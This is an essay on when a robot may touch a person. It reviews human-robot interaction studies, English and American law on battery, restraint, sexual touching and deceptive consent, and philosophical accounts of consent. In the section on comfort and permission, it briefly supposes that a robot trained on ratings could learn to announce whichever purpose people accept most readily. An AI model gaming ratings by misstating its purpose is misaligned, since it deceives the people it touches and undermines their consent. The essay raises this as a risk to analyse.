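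A later experiment seems to show the opposite. According to *The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021), people in a similar hospital setting reported feeling safer and more comfortable with Pepper, a humanoid robot, when it announced the touch. Together, the results support designing the announcement carefully, and perhaps making it earlier and more quietly. They do not justify touching people without telling them, because a person who finds a warning unpleasant may still need it in order to refuse.

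### Other robots and other kinds of touch

Later work supports the preference for instrumental touch, but the movements were less closely matched. Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo, in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver* (2022), showed 163 people videos of a robot with a patient. In one video, the robot said it would take the patient's temperature and held his wrist for ten seconds. In the other, it patted his arm after he said he was worried about his migraines. On a scale from 1 to 9, viewers who saw the robot touch him rated the first touch 7.32 for appropriateness and the second 4.50. However, a hold and a pat are different movements, and the viewers were judging a touch that somebody else received.

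The same viewers thought Nao, a small humanoid robot, was warmer and more competent when it touched the patient than when it did not. Touch made no such difference for Stretch, a more machine-like robot. So viewers may have disliked comforting touch partly because they doubted that a particular machine was a suitable source of comfort. Several called the pat "creepy", and one said it was not appropriate for a robot to touch anyone to comfort them.

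Touch without a practical task can still affect people. Hoffmann and Krämer had a Nao robot counsel 48 students and touch some of them on the hand. Those students felt better afterwards and were more likely to do what the robot asked, but they did not rate the robot or the conversation more highly. Psychologists had already found similar effects between people. In one experiment, customers left larger tips when a waitress briefly touched their hand or shoulder. If a robot's touch makes people more compliant, a robot that asks for permission while already holding someone's hand may get a yes that it would not have got without touching them.

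The newest of these experiments varied the form of contact and kept its purpose the same. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), a robot accompanied 24 people aged 68 to 88 along a ten-metre path. Each person walked without contact, with a hand on the robot's wrist, with linked arms, and with a forearm resting on the robot's forearm.

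| Contact | Median force (N) | Pleasantness of contact (out of 5) | Overall rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | Not applicable | 8.62 |
| Hand on wrist | 9.0 | 4.54 | 8.46 |
| Linked arms | 5.9 | 3.50 | 7.42 |
| Forearm on forearm | 14.3 | 4.54 | 8.92 |

The 1.2 N without contact is measurement error, since the team estimated force from the torques in the robot's joints. People gave their highest overall rating to the contact with the most force and their lowest to linking arms, which involved the least. Linking arms left them the least room to move away, and Leven and colleagues think this imposed closeness, along with the hard plastic arm, explains the low ratings. In the other two forms of contact, people could let go by lifting their hand or arm.

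The stress measurements did not match the ratings. Skin responses were slightly stronger when people rested a forearm on the robot than when they walked without contact, even though they rated the forearm contact higher overall. The robot's warm surface may have affected the sensors. These people placed their own hand or arm on the robot when it asked them to, whereas Cody's participants lay still while the robot reached for them. We may therefore learn little about one experiment from the other's ratings.

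### PrioriTouch and the comfort threshold

In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned people's preferences into a rule for controlling a robot. They first surveyed 98 adults, half of whom reported a disability. Each person imagined a soft, human-shaped home helper and was given a drawing of the body divided into 37 regions, on which they marked where they would be comfortable with its touch. They did this for functional assistance, emergencies and sympathy. People chose the arms and hands most often and hardly ever the buttocks or genitals.

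The robot needs a maximum force for each body part, which the team calculated as

f_max = 0.7 × f_pain × S.

Here f_pain is a published pain limit for that part, and S is the number of times people selected the part divided by the number of times they selected the most popular part. If the pain limit is 100 N and people selected a part half as often as the most popular one, the maximum is 0.7 × 100 × 0.5 = 35 N.

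This calculation allows a robot to touch people gently even where they were reluctant to be touched at all. If people chose a region only a tenth as often as the most popular one, the formula would still allow 7 N there, even for a person who had left that region blank. The formula also has no term for purpose, so the same limit applies to washing, catching and comforting someone, even though the survey had asked about these separately.

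The rest of the method deals with a practical difficulty. A robot that reaches across someone to wash an arm may press on the belly and shoulder at the same time, and easing off one can mean pressing harder on the other. The controller therefore ranks its aims, which are to follow the planned path and to keep the force on each body part below its maximum. A lower-ranked aim may use only the movements that don't disturb a higher-ranked one, much as a person can swing an elbow while keeping a palm flat on the table. In symbols, the torque sent to the joints is

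τ = N₁τ₁ + N₂τ₂ + N₃τ₃ + …,

where τ₁ is the torque that the top-ranked aim requires, τ₂ the torque for the second, and so on. Each N is a matrix that removes whatever would interfere with the aims ranked above. N₁ removes nothing. If the belly ranks above the path, the robot eases off the belly even if it leaves part of the arm unwashed.

A learning algorithm chooses the ranking. It fills the places from the top down, each time picking the candidate with the best score, which is the predicted result plus a bonus for options it has rarely tried. Its inputs are the largest force on each body part, the robot's distance from its planned path, and the places already filled. When a person complains, for instance by saying "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot withdraws its arm and lowers the maximum force for that part. Before resuming, it tests new rankings on a simulated copy of the person. These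 pauses averaged about 52 seconds and became shorter as the estimates improved.

Eight people without visible mobility problems tried the system in a bed-bathing task, with ground coffee as the dirt. Seven preferred it to a simpler method that reordered the aims whenever the force exceeded a limit, but its average ratings were only slightly higher for comfort (4.82 against 4.65 out of 5) and safety (4.65 against 4.59). The clearest gain was in how well the robot washed (3.06 against 2.53).

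The algorithm's inputs, which Madan and colleagues call its "context" (a standard term in machine learning), include nothing about what the person agreed to or why the robot is touching them. Feedback consists of a body part and one of four changes in force: much less, a little less, a little more or much more. This format can represent "my stomach hurts a bit", but its closest equivalent to "don't touch my stomach" is much less force. (In a trial, the person can presumably also tell the researchers to stop.) The method is a sensible way to make a bed bath more comfortable for someone who has agreed to one, but it was not built to find out whether they have agreed.

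### Comfort is a poor guide to permission

The students who heard that Cody was cleaning them were responding to a statement that was not really true. Their arms were not dirty, and the same program ran whatever the robot said. The ratings therefore reflected the purpose people believed the touch had. The impostor's patient also believes the examination is genuine, and would probably rate it as necessary and appropriate. A robot trained to earn high ratings could learn to announce whichever purpose people accept most readily.

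Chen and colleagues' experiment also raises the question of whether participants had consented to the robot wiping their forearms. Everybody signed a consent form and heard about the risks, which included undesirable contact with the robot. But the experimenter then explained that the robot would mimic nursing tasks by gesturing, and the participants did not know that it would reach out and touch them. An ethics board had approved the procedure, and a light touch on the forearm is about as harmless as touch can be. Still, whether they consented to the wiping depends on what they had been told and what they understood by it. Their later ratings could not settle this, even if all 56 had enjoyed the touch.

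How comfortable contact feels does not determine whether it is permitted. A patient may hate having a wound cleaned and still want the nurse to carry on. The visitor in the waiting room may find the unexpected massage fairly pleasant and still be entitled to object to it. Someone in cardiac arrest cannot rate chest compressions, and anyone who could would rate them as very uncomfortable.

Averages are also a limited guide to consent, because each person gives permission only for their own body. A survey of 98 people is a reasonable place to start when designing a robot for someone else, who will probably mind a touch on the arm less than one on the thigh. But if she doesn't want the robot to touch her arm, it doesn't matter that the people surveyed chose arms most often.

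## How does the law tell lawful from unlawful touching?

Courts and legislators had to distinguish a surgeon's cut from a stabbing long before robots touched people. The rules below come mostly from England and the United States, and some differ in other countries. People apply each rule by answering a series of questions. They could answer some of these with a *motion sensor*, meaning here any instrument that records where a hand or tool is, how fast it moves and how hard it presses.

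### Battery and the contacts of daily life

In the common law, which judges build up case by case, touching someone without lawful justification is *battery*. In England, battery is both a crime and a civil wrong for which the person touched can claim damages. It requires no injury or pain, so an unwanted stroke of the cheek is enough.

Judges allow contact without consent if people generally accept it in daily life, such as jostling in a busy street or tapping someone's shoulder to get their attention, because ordinary life would be unworkable otherwise. The leading case, Collins v Wilcock (1984), closely resembles the care worker's grip at the front door. A police officer wanted to question a woman she suspected of soliciting. When the woman walked away, the officer took hold of her arm to stop her, without arresting her. The woman scratched the officer, and a magistrate convicted her of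 assaulting an officer in the execution of her duty. The High Court quashed the conviction because the officer had no power to detain the woman, so the hold was itself a battery, although touching the same arm to get her attention would have been lawful.

Judges have disagreed about whether the touch must also be hostile. In Wilson v Pringle (1987), a case about horseplay between schoolboys, the Court of Appeal held that it must. Lord Goff doubted this in Re F (1990), pointing out that a surgeon who operates mistakenly believing that the patient has agreed commits a battery without any hostility. If he was right, the massage therapist's kind intentions are no defence to kneading the visitor's shoulders.

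An English court has to answer roughly these questions:

1. Did one person touch another? A motion sensor can usually tell.
2. Did they do it intentionally or recklessly? A sensor may distinguish a stumble from a deliberate reach, but not always.
3. Was it an ordinary contact of daily life? This depends on place and custom, since the same nudge means one thing on a packed train and another in an empty carriage.
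4. Did the person touched give valid consent? Their movements may offer clues but can't settle it.
5. If not, was there some other lawful authority, such as an emergency, self-defence or a power of arrest? A motion sensor cannot tell.

The amount of physical harm also matters, because people cannot consent to every injury. The Court of Appeal reviewed this part of the law in *Alazawi v Rex* (2026), an appeal about religious circumcision. Consent is generally no defence once someone intends or causes actual bodily harm, unless the activity is one that the courts accept, such as surgery, tattooing, ear-piercing or boxing. In 2018, the court refused to add body modification to these exceptions. A tattooist had split customers' tongues and removed an ear and a nipple. The customers had asked for this, were fully informed and suffered no complications, but their consent gave him no defence.

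A surgeon could lawfully remove an ear for a medical reason. Lord Mustill said in an earlier case that many of a surgeon's acts "would be very serious crimes if done by anyone else". Consent is enough by itself only up to a certain degree of injury. Beyond that, a court must also consider what kind of activity caused the injury and who carried it out.

### A hospital rule on restraint

American hospitals that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the two main public health insurance programmes, must follow the restraint rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, 42 CFR 482.13(e). The rule first defines a restraint by its effect, as any manual method, device, material or equipment that immobilises a patient or reduces their ability to move their arms, legs, body or head freely. A separate clause covers drugs.

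The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which wrote the rule, explained in the Federal Register in 2006 that defining restraint by its effect spared it the "otherwise impossible task" of naming every device and practice that can stop a patient moving. But the definition alone would also cover a plaster cast, or a nurse steadying a patient's arm for a blood test. CMS therefore excluded prescribed orthopaedic devices, bandages and protective helmets. It also excluded holding a patient for a routine examination or test, to protect them from falling out of bed, or to let them take part in activities without risk of physical harm. Anyone applying the exclusions for holding has to know the purpose of the hold.

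A hold that counts as a restraint is not automatically forbidden. Staff must answer further questions about it:

| Question | Could a motion sensor settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the hold or device reduce the patient's ability to move freely? | Largely |
| Is it for an excluded purpose, such as a routine examination or preventing a fall from bed? | No |
| If not, is it needed for someone's immediate physical safety? | Sometimes, for example if the patient is hitting someone |
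| Are staff using it to coerce, discipline or retaliate, or for their own convenience? | No |
| Would anything less restrictive work? | No, though it could help to compare two holds |
| Has an authorised practitioner ordered it? | No, but a record could |
| Has the order run out? | No, but a clock and the record could |
| Is the restraint still necessary? | Partly |

An order to restrain a violent or self-destructive adult lasts up to four hours. The limit is two hours for patients aged 9 to 17 and one hour for younger children. Practitioners can renew the order for up to 24 hours in total, after which one of them must see the patient before writing a new one. Staff must end the restraint as early as possible, even if the order has time left. A hold, like the care worker's grip, can therefore become unlawful even if the physical contact stays the same.

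Whether raised bed rails count as a restraint depends heavily on why they are raised. Raising the rails to stop a sedated patient from rolling out of bed is not a restraint, but raising all four to stop a patient from getting up is, even though the rails may be in the same position both times. The number of rails gives some guidance, since CMS says that raising fewer than four would not necessarily restrict a patient's movement. Otherwise, CMS leaves the question to clinical judgement.

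Under this rule, a patient's agreement does not stop a restraint from being a restraint. CMS gives the example of a husband who asks staff to tie his frail wife into bed so that she won't wander. CMS says his request should prompt staff to assess her but is not sufficient grounds for tying her down, and it says the same of a request from the patient herself. Refusal, however, can turn a permitted hold into a restraint. According to CMS, holding a patient against their will in a way that restricts movement is a restraint, and patients may refuse even a routine examination. An engineer who programmed a robot from the list of exclusions alone would miss this, because the list leaves out the patient's will.

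Whether an act counts as restraint under the rule also depends on who is involved. Picking up a toddler to comfort them is not a restraint, and the rule does not cover handcuffs that police officers use on a prisoner in hospital. One commenter proposed classing holds by hand as the least restrictive restraints and belts or cuffs as the most restrictive. CMS refused, partly because several of the patient deaths reported by a newspaper had happened while staff were holding the patient. The agency thought poor assessment, technique or monitoring could make many kinds of restraint dangerous, so the kind used was a poor guide to the danger.

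### Section 78 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003

Several offences in England and Wales apply only when a touching is sexual, and section 78 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* defines that word. A court has to decide what a reasonable person would consider, in this order:

| Question | If yes | If no | Could a motion sensor settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the touching sexual by its nature, whatever the circumstances or anyone's purpose? | It is sexual | Ask the next question | Often |
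| Could it be sexual, given its nature? | Ask the next question | It is not sexual | Partly |
| Do the circumstances, or any person's purpose, make it sexual? | It is sexual | It is not sexual | No |

An intimate medical examination is a typical example of an act that may or may not be sexual, so a court has to consider its circumstances and purpose. A handshake is not ambiguous in this way, and the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Rape and Sexual Offences*, advises that a secret fetish does not make an act sexual if the act could not be sexual by its nature. Because courts consider an act's nature first, they don't have to investigate the motive behind every handshake, but they also ignore some hidden motives.

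The Act refers to the purpose of "any person", whereas the guidance mentions only the defendant's. The Act's wider wording could matter if one person sets up a robot and another tells it to touch a patient. Under the guidance, taking hold of someone's clothing can also count as touching them, so a robot that measured only the force on a person's skin might miss contact that legally counts as touching.

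Sexual touching can be lawful. To prove sexual assault, prosecutors must show that the touching was sexual and intentional, that the other person did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they consented.

### What counts as consent to the same act?

The Court of Appeal case *R v Tabassum* (2000) closely resembles the example of the impostor in the white coat. Navid Tabassum asked women to take part in a breast cancer survey, which he said would help him build a database for doctors. Two women let him examine their breasts, and a third let him use a stethoscope beneath her bra. All three said they agreed only because they thought he had medical qualifications or relevant training. He had sold drugs to hospitals and once scored 86% in an exam largely about breast cancer, but he had neither the qualifications nor the training.

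His barrister argued that the women knew how he would touch them and had agreed to it. There was also no evidence of a sexual motive. The court still upheld his convictions for indecent assault, an offence that the 2003 Act later replaced. The judges held that the women had consented to the *nature* of the act but not its *quality*, because they had agreed only to touching for a medical purpose. The judges relied on the purpose the women had agreed to and called the defendant's motive irrelevant, so it did not matter whether he sincerely wanted to help with cancer research.

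Two years earlier, the same court had reached the opposite result in the case of a dentist, Diana Richardson. The Independent's *Suspended dentist did not assault her patients* (1998) reported that she had kept treating patients without telling them that the General Dental Council had suspended her. Prosecutors argued only that the patients were mistaken about her identity. The court rejected this argument, saying that the patients knew who she was and that "identity" does not ordinarily include a licence to practise. It quashed her convictions for assault, but suggested that the patients might have a civil claim for damages.

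The usual way to reconcile the cases is to say that Richardson's patients received real dentistry from a trained dentist, whereas Tabassum's examinations were not really medical. But the prosecutors in Richardson's case chose not to argue about the nature or quality of the treatment. Tabassum's barrister told the judges that, under their reasoning, a case like Richardson's would now count as assault, and the judges did not say whether he was right.

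The Court of Appeal narrowed the gap in *R v Melin* (2019). Ozan Melin was not medically qualified but gave women what he claimed were Botox injections, and two of them suffered serious harm. The court accepted that being a doctor can be part of someone's identity, so pretending to be one can invalidate consent if the patient agreed on the condition that a doctor would treat her. It upheld one conviction but quashed the other because of the timing of the lie. The second woman had already come back for a free top-up when he told her he was a cosmetic surgeon, about half a minute before the injection, and the judges could not see how the lie could have affected her decision.

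The court distinguished Richardson's case partly because she had kept silent, while Melin had allegedly lied. This is hard to reconcile with *Regina v Richardson*, where the judges said that the kind of mistake the patient made matters, not how it came about. English law is therefore clearer about the extremes than about the cases between them. Consent can be invalid if someone only pretends to be a doctor, but a patient who would have refused treatment had they known their dentist was suspended may still have consented to it.

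### Ian Paterson's unnecessary operations

Tabassum and Melin lacked medical qualifications, but Ian Paterson was a consultant breast surgeon. In 2017, a jury convicted him of 17 counts of wounding with intent and three of inflicting grievous bodily harm, for operations on ten private patients. Paterson had exaggerated the patients' risk of cancer, and the judge told him that none of the operations was necessary for their health (Baker, 2017, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Jeremy Baker*).

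One of them, John Ingram, had a common benign swelling that needed no surgery. Paterson told him that he had "pre-cancer" and later led him to believe that he would inevitably develop cancer unless he had both breasts removed. Ingram agreed to the operation. A film of it might have looked much like a film of lawful surgery on a man with cancer. The evidence against Paterson was the test results and what he had said about them.

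The case therefore bears on the question of identical movements. Paterson's patients knew who he was, that he was a surgeon and what he would cut, but they were wrong about the reason for the operation. *What can we learn from Ian Paterson's conviction for criminally harmful surgery* (University of Manchester, 2017) explains that all surgeons wound their patients intentionally, but for the patients' benefit. Informed consent is necessary but not sufficient to make surgery lawful.

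To convict Paterson, the jury had to be sure that no responsible body of breast surgeons would have given his advice, that he knew this, and that he intended to cause grievous bodily harm. Because the crime requires that knowledge, a surgeon who honestly misreads a scan and performs the same unnecessary operation has not committed it, though the surgeon may owe the patient compensation for negligence.

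*R v Paterson* (2022) has limits as a precedent. The Court of Appeal was refusing Paterson permission to appeal, which he had sought more than three years late, and the judges left a full discussion of the earlier cases for another occasion. His new barrister argued that only a deception about the doctor's identity, or about the nature and purpose of the act, could invalidate consent. The judges answered that Paterson had deceived his patients for an improper purpose, and that an operation without a proper medical purpose is not proper medical treatment.

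### Emergencies and refusals made in advance

A person in cardiac arrest cannot consent to chest compressions. Lord Mustill said that when an emergency creates a need for action, the law deems there to be a substitute for consent. Lord Goff set out the conditions in Re F. The rescuer must have no practical way to communicate with the person being helped, and must act reasonably in that person's best interests. His simplest example was someone who drags another person out of the path of a car. The same pull would be battery if the pedestrian were in no danger.

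Even in an emergency, a rescuer may not override a person's known wishes. In the Canadian case Malette v Shulman (1990), an unconscious woman arrived at a hospital after a car crash, carrying a card that refused blood transfusions on religious grounds. The doctor knew about the card but gave her blood because he believed she would otherwise die. She recovered and sued him, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of 20,000 Canadian dollars for battery, even though he had acted competently and for her medical benefit.

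In England and Wales, adults can refuse resuscitation in advance under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Because the treatment could save their life, the refusal must be in writing, be signed by the person and a witness, and state that it applies even if their life is at risk. It takes effect only once they lack the capacity to decide, and only if it fits the situation. It then has the same force as a conscious patient's refusal. The rule for American hospitals likewise gives patients a right to make advance directives and have staff comply with them, within the limits of other regulations.

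The patient's condition alone does not determine whether chest compressions are lawful, because the patient may have validly refused them in advance. Even perfect medical sensors could not detect that refusal. If two people are in cardiac arrest with the same chance of survival, and a paramedic knows that one of them has made such a refusal, the paramedic may lawfully resuscitate only the other.

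What the paramedic knows also matters. Under the Act, someone who gives treatment is not liable unless they are satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists, and someone who withholds treatment is protected if they reasonably believe that one does. A paramedic who finds no document is therefore not liable for starting compressions, even if a valid refusal turns up later. A "do not attempt resuscitation" form may not settle the matter, because it usually records a clinician's recommendation and, in England, is not itself a legally binding refusal.

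### Restraining a person who lacks capacity

If the resident heading for the front door can decide for herself whether to go out, the care worker may not hold her back just because it is cold or the decision is unwise. The 2005 Act requires people to assume that an adult has capacity unless there is evidence otherwise. The test is whether she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. It applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so someone who cannot manage her finances may still be able to decide to go for a walk.

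If she lacks the capacity to make that decision, the worker may restrain her only if they reasonably believe that she lacks it, that the restraint is in her best interests and that it is necessary to prevent harm to her. The restraint must also be proportionate to how likely and serious the harm is. Holding her arm for a few seconds while a lorry passes could meet these conditions, but holding it all afternoon because the home is short of staff would not. Keeping someone under continuous control in a place she may not leave generally requires separate legal authorisation.

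The Act counts restricting a person's liberty of movement as restraint whether or not they resist, so a robot could not infer from a lack of struggle that it was not restraining someone. A resident who has learned that pulling away is useless may stand still, with hardly any force between her arm and the hand holding it.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

All these rules depend partly on physical facts, such as whether there was contact, whether a patient could move or whether an injury was serious. Much of the rest depends on consent and purpose, and the drafters often relied on a standard of reasonableness where they could not list the answers in advance. A jury may have to decide what a reasonable person would consider sexual, or whether any responsible group of surgeons would have recommended an operation. Such standards can cover situations that no drafter foresaw, but people may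 not know until afterwards whether they met them.

Alazawi's barrister made this complaint about circumcisions by people without medical training, which Parliament had not regulated. He argued that his client could not have known in advance what standard of care the jury would apply. But when the judges pressed him, he accepted that some circumcisions must be too unsafe to be lawful, even with the parents' consent. An engineer programming a robot to follow such a standard would face a similar difficulty, because the robot needs a threshold before it touches anyone.

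### Who answers for a robot's touch?

These rules apply to people and institutions, and a robot cannot stand trial or pay damages. If someone deliberately uses a robot to touch another person, the law can treat the robot much like any other tool. Under the prosecutors' guidance, touching includes contact with any part of the body "or with anything else", which would seem to include a robot arm. The American hospital rule makes the hospital responsible for its patients' rights. A robot arm that pins a patient to a bed is a mechanical device that restricts movement, so the hospital would have to justify using it, as it would a strap.

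Manufacturers may also have to pay when a defective robot injures someone. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, among other losses, but an unwanted touch may cause none of these.

A robot's unwanted touch may fall outside both main kinds of claim, battery and negligence. In English law, battery generally requires that somebody intended the contact or, in a criminal case, was reckless about it, even if nobody was hurt. Negligence covers unintended contact, but only if the claimant suffered damage. Suppose a massage robot mistakes a visitor for its client, rolls over and gently kneads her shoulders. If an employee had pointed the robot at her, the employee's mistake would be no defence to battery.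 But if the robot chose her by itself and its owner had no reason to expect the error, nobody intended to touch her and nobody may have been careless. Unless she is injured, she may have no claim against anyone, although a therapist who did the same thing would have committed a battery.

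## Why do consent and purpose change what contact is permissible?

The legality of touching someone depends partly on consent and purpose, but courts rarely explain why a client's consent should matter so much when the therapist's hands do the same thing either way. Moral philosophers who have tried to explain it broadly agree that consent changes what people may do to each other, but they disagree about how. They disagree much more about whether purpose changes it too.

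### Waiving a claim

In moral philosophy, a *claim* is a right against another person, who has a matching duty. Everybody has a claim that others not touch them. People who consent waive this claim for a specific person and contact, so that person no longer has a duty to avoid that contact. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compares this power to magic because a nod is enough to remove another person's duty.

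If nobody could waive their right not to be touched, that right would protect people from unwanted touch but also rule out haircuts, hugs and dental check-ups. *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (Healey, 2022) quotes Seana Shiffrin's argument that people therefore need the power to let others in as well as to keep them out.

Not everyone thinks that consent removes the duty. Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, distinguishes eight accounts of what consent does. On two of them, it only stops the person who gave it from complaining later, and the act may still be a serious wrong. On the other six, it gives real permission. The permission accounts fit the massage better, because the client who booked it isn't overlooking a wrong that the therapist does her. But permission removes only one objection. A client who waives her claim not to be touched doesn't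 release the therapist from a promise to be somewhere else at that time.

### A state of mind or a message?

Suppose the visitor in the waiting room secretly hopes that the therapist will massage her shoulders, but says nothing. According to the *mental view*, she may have consented. Hurd argues that consent matters because it expresses autonomy, which is the ability to change one's rights and duties by an act of will, and that an act of will takes place in the mind. Kimberly Ferzan agrees that choosing is enough. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016), Alexander, Hurd and Westen accept that a promise must reach the other person, but deny that consent must.

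According to the *behavioural view*, people consent only if they do something to express it. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described consent as behaviour that a person expects to change someone else's rights or duties, and expects others to understand that way. Dougherty (2019) also defends the behavioural view in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, and had earlier argued that consent must be communicated when the stakes are high. Victor Tadros takes a position in between. He thinks that a person must try to communicate but need not succeed, as Dougherty explains in *On Wrongs and Crimes*.

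Healey reports that Renée Bolinger argues for the behavioural view by imagining a world in which a surgeon may operate only if the patient stably wants the operation, whatever the patient says. Arnold asks Beth for surgery that would improve his life but isn't strictly necessary. Beth can't tell whether he will change his mind as soon as she begins, or whether he is lying to claim compensation. If she is conscientious, she might refuse, and Arnold would go without an operation he really wants. People avoid this problem by treating certain words and gestures as consent. Arnold can then give permission by saying yes, and he bears the risk that he has misjudged his own wishes.

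Like Beth, a robot can observe only what people say and do. The dispute therefore matters less to rule-writers than it seems, because even on the mental view, the therapist shouldn't massage a silent visitor on a hunch. The views differ more over someone who says yes, under no pressure, while privately wanting to be left alone. On the mental view, a robot that then massages her has touched her without consent, though perhaps nobody is to blame. On Bolinger's view, the robot had permission. Other behavioural views require both the attitude and the behaviour, so they agree with the mental view that she didn't consent.

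### What a "yes" covers

The impostor's patient has undoubtedly said yes to something. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, argues that evidence about how to interpret a person's consent determines which acts it permits. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, sets out the principle in full. An act is within the scope of consent if three conditions hold:

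- the person has given consent and has not withdrawn it;
- the reliable evidence already available sufficiently supports the interpretation that they meant it to cover this act;
- the evidence would still support this after the other party had made the checks that diligence requires.

Suppose a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and the doctor isn't sure whether the patient understood that it was a biopsy. On Dougherty's principle, the consent does not yet cover a biopsy. If the doctor learns more about how the patient speaks and finds that the patient did understand, the consent comes to cover it, although the patient has done nothing further. Ichikawa finds this strange, and prefers to say that the patient consented all along and that the doctor had a separate duty to check. On this view, a doctor who skipped the check would be careless but would not have assaulted the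 patient.

In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Dougherty proposed a different test, under which consent is invalid if one person deceives another about a *deal breaker*, a fact that would have led them to refuse had they known it. In *Not What I Agreed To* (2021), Tilton and Ichikawa suggest that deception can instead leave the consent valid, but as consent to something other than what happened. They rely partly on what words conventionally mean.

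All these approaches imply that the impostor acts wrongly. His lack of qualifications is a deal breaker for the patient, "examination" conventionally implies an examiner with some training, and he has excellent evidence that the patient meant this. The approaches differ over less obvious deal breakers. Ichikawa objects that, where many patients are xenophobic, Dougherty's later principle seems to require a doctor with a foreign degree to ask each patient about it. Under that principle, a doctor who didn't ask would apparently commit an assault, even against patients who wouldn't mind.

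Similar problems could arise with robots. A patient who agrees to "a robot examination" may assume that software moves the arm, when an operator in another building does. For Tilton and Ichikawa, whether the patient's consent covers this would depend on what the phrase conventionally means. Too few people have used it often enough to settle its meaning, so it would be safer to tell the patient that an operator controls the arm.

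### Control and recognition

Most philosophers say that consent matters because it gives people control over who may touch them. Healey calls this the Gate Opener Model and thinks it is incomplete. He imagines a woman, Mary, who can raise a barrier around her body at will. Her husband Ted doesn't think he needs her consent to have sex with her, but she raises the barrier whenever she doesn't want to, so he can't touch her. Mary has complete control, yet something is plainly wrong with the marriage.

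Healey argues that people also want others to recognise their authority over their own bodies and be guided by it. On his Relational Model, consent allows a valuable kind of interaction in which both people understand that one will act only with the other's permission. Defenders of the Gate Opener Model could reply that Ted is disrespectful, but that this has nothing to do with consent. Healey answers that Ted could stop being disrespectful only by letting Mary's consent guide him, so control cannot be the only reason for having rules of consent.

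A reliable stop button on a massage robot works much like Mary's barrier. If a robot starts massaging anyone within reach and stops when they press the button, they control the contact in one sense, but they have to defend themselves against it. A robot that waits to be asked treats people better, even if both robots end up touching the same people for the same length of time. It is harder to say whether a robot can recognise anyone's authority in the way Healey means. His argument is mainly about friends and sexual partners, and he extends it only tentatively to a surgeon the patient has just met. But a patient can still have the right understanding with the people who set up the robot.

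Healey also concludes that a sign of consent should be public, meaning that both people can observe it and both know that they can. He compares it to a traffic light that two drivers can see, each knowing that the other can see it too. A patient's nod isn't public if it's outside the robot's field of view, or if it's in view but the patient can't tell whether the robot registered it.

### Rescuing someone who cannot answer

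A person in cardiac arrest can't waive their claim against being touched, so the rescuer needs another justification. One candidate is *presumed consent*, the idea that the rescuer may assume this person would want help because almost anyone in this position would. Another is *necessity*, the idea that the person's death without compressions would be bad enough to justify contact that would normally infringe their claim.

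Both justify ordinary rescues, but neither is enough by itself. Presumed consent doesn't easily justify resuscitating a baby, who has never had views about resuscitation. It also allows too much. Suppose a medical student wants to practise palpation on a sedated patient, and nine in ten patients agree when asked beforehand. The student could presume that this patient would have agreed, and would probably be right. But someone could have asked before the sedation, and the patient loses nothing if the student waits. Presumed consent can replace actual consent only when nobody can ask in time and delay would harm the patient.

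Necessity explains why urgency matters, but not why a refusal does. A paramedic who knows that a patient has refused resuscitation in advance can no longer presume consent. Yet the patient will still die without compressions, so the argument from necessity seems as strong as before. To explain why the paramedic must stop, a defender of necessity has to add that preventing harm to someone doesn't override that person's own decision about their body. T. M. Scanlon gives a reason for this in *Intention and Permissibility* (Scanlon and Dancy, 2000). He holds that each person has a special authority over their own life and body, which nobody could reasonably reject. Necessity can then justify rescuing a person who is unable to use that authority, unless they have already used it to refuse.

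*Doctrine of Double Effect*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a similar point about dying patients. It criticises the assumption that a patient in pain would welcome an earlier death, since some patients value a few more hours with their families. It adds that a doctor's compassion doesn't override the patient's preferences about this.

A refusal that nobody knows about is different because presumed consent depends on the available evidence, so the paramedic who finds no document still has a justification for starting treatment. One could also say that the paramedic infringes the patient's claim but is blameless. On either account, a rule can reasonably require the paramedic to start if it also requires a quick check for a refusal in the places where one is likely to be. The justification ends when a refusal turns up, or when the patient regains consciousness and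 says no.

### Double effect and the intention behind a touch

According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to a good end. The usual version has four conditions. The act must be good or at least neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the harm must not be the means to the good effect, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm. A standard example contrasts a bomber who attacks a military target, knowing that some civilians will die, with one who kills the same number of civilians to demoralise the enemy.

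Chest compressions seem to fit the doctrine well. The rescuer foresees that ribs may break, but the fractures don't help circulate blood, and survival outweighs them. Palpation fits less neatly because the examiner may press to find out where it hurts, which makes causing pain part of the method. The doctrine's defenders need not forbid this, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it a misreading to treat every intended harm as wrong, and mentions a dentist who probes a tooth and asks the patient where it hurts. The examiner also causes a little pain for the patient's own benefit, and may have the patient's consent.

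Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks that intention doesn't determine whether an act is permissible. *Physician-Assisted Suicide* (Thomson, 1999) discusses a dying patient who wants a drug that will relieve his pain but also kill him. According to Scanlon, she considers it absurd to say that the doctor may give the drug if she intends only to relieve the pain, but not if she intends the death. A doctor who dislikes the patient and relishes the thought of his death has a serious fault, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a nicer doctor.

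Scanlon develops this into a distinction between using a moral principle to decide what one may do and using it afterwards to judge how well someone else decided. A prime minister who asks whether a planned air raid is permissible needs to know about the target and the expected deaths, and it would be odd to tell her that the answer depends on her intentions. Similarly, someone who breaks a promise for money has reasoned badly, but the act is wrong because it breaks the promise.

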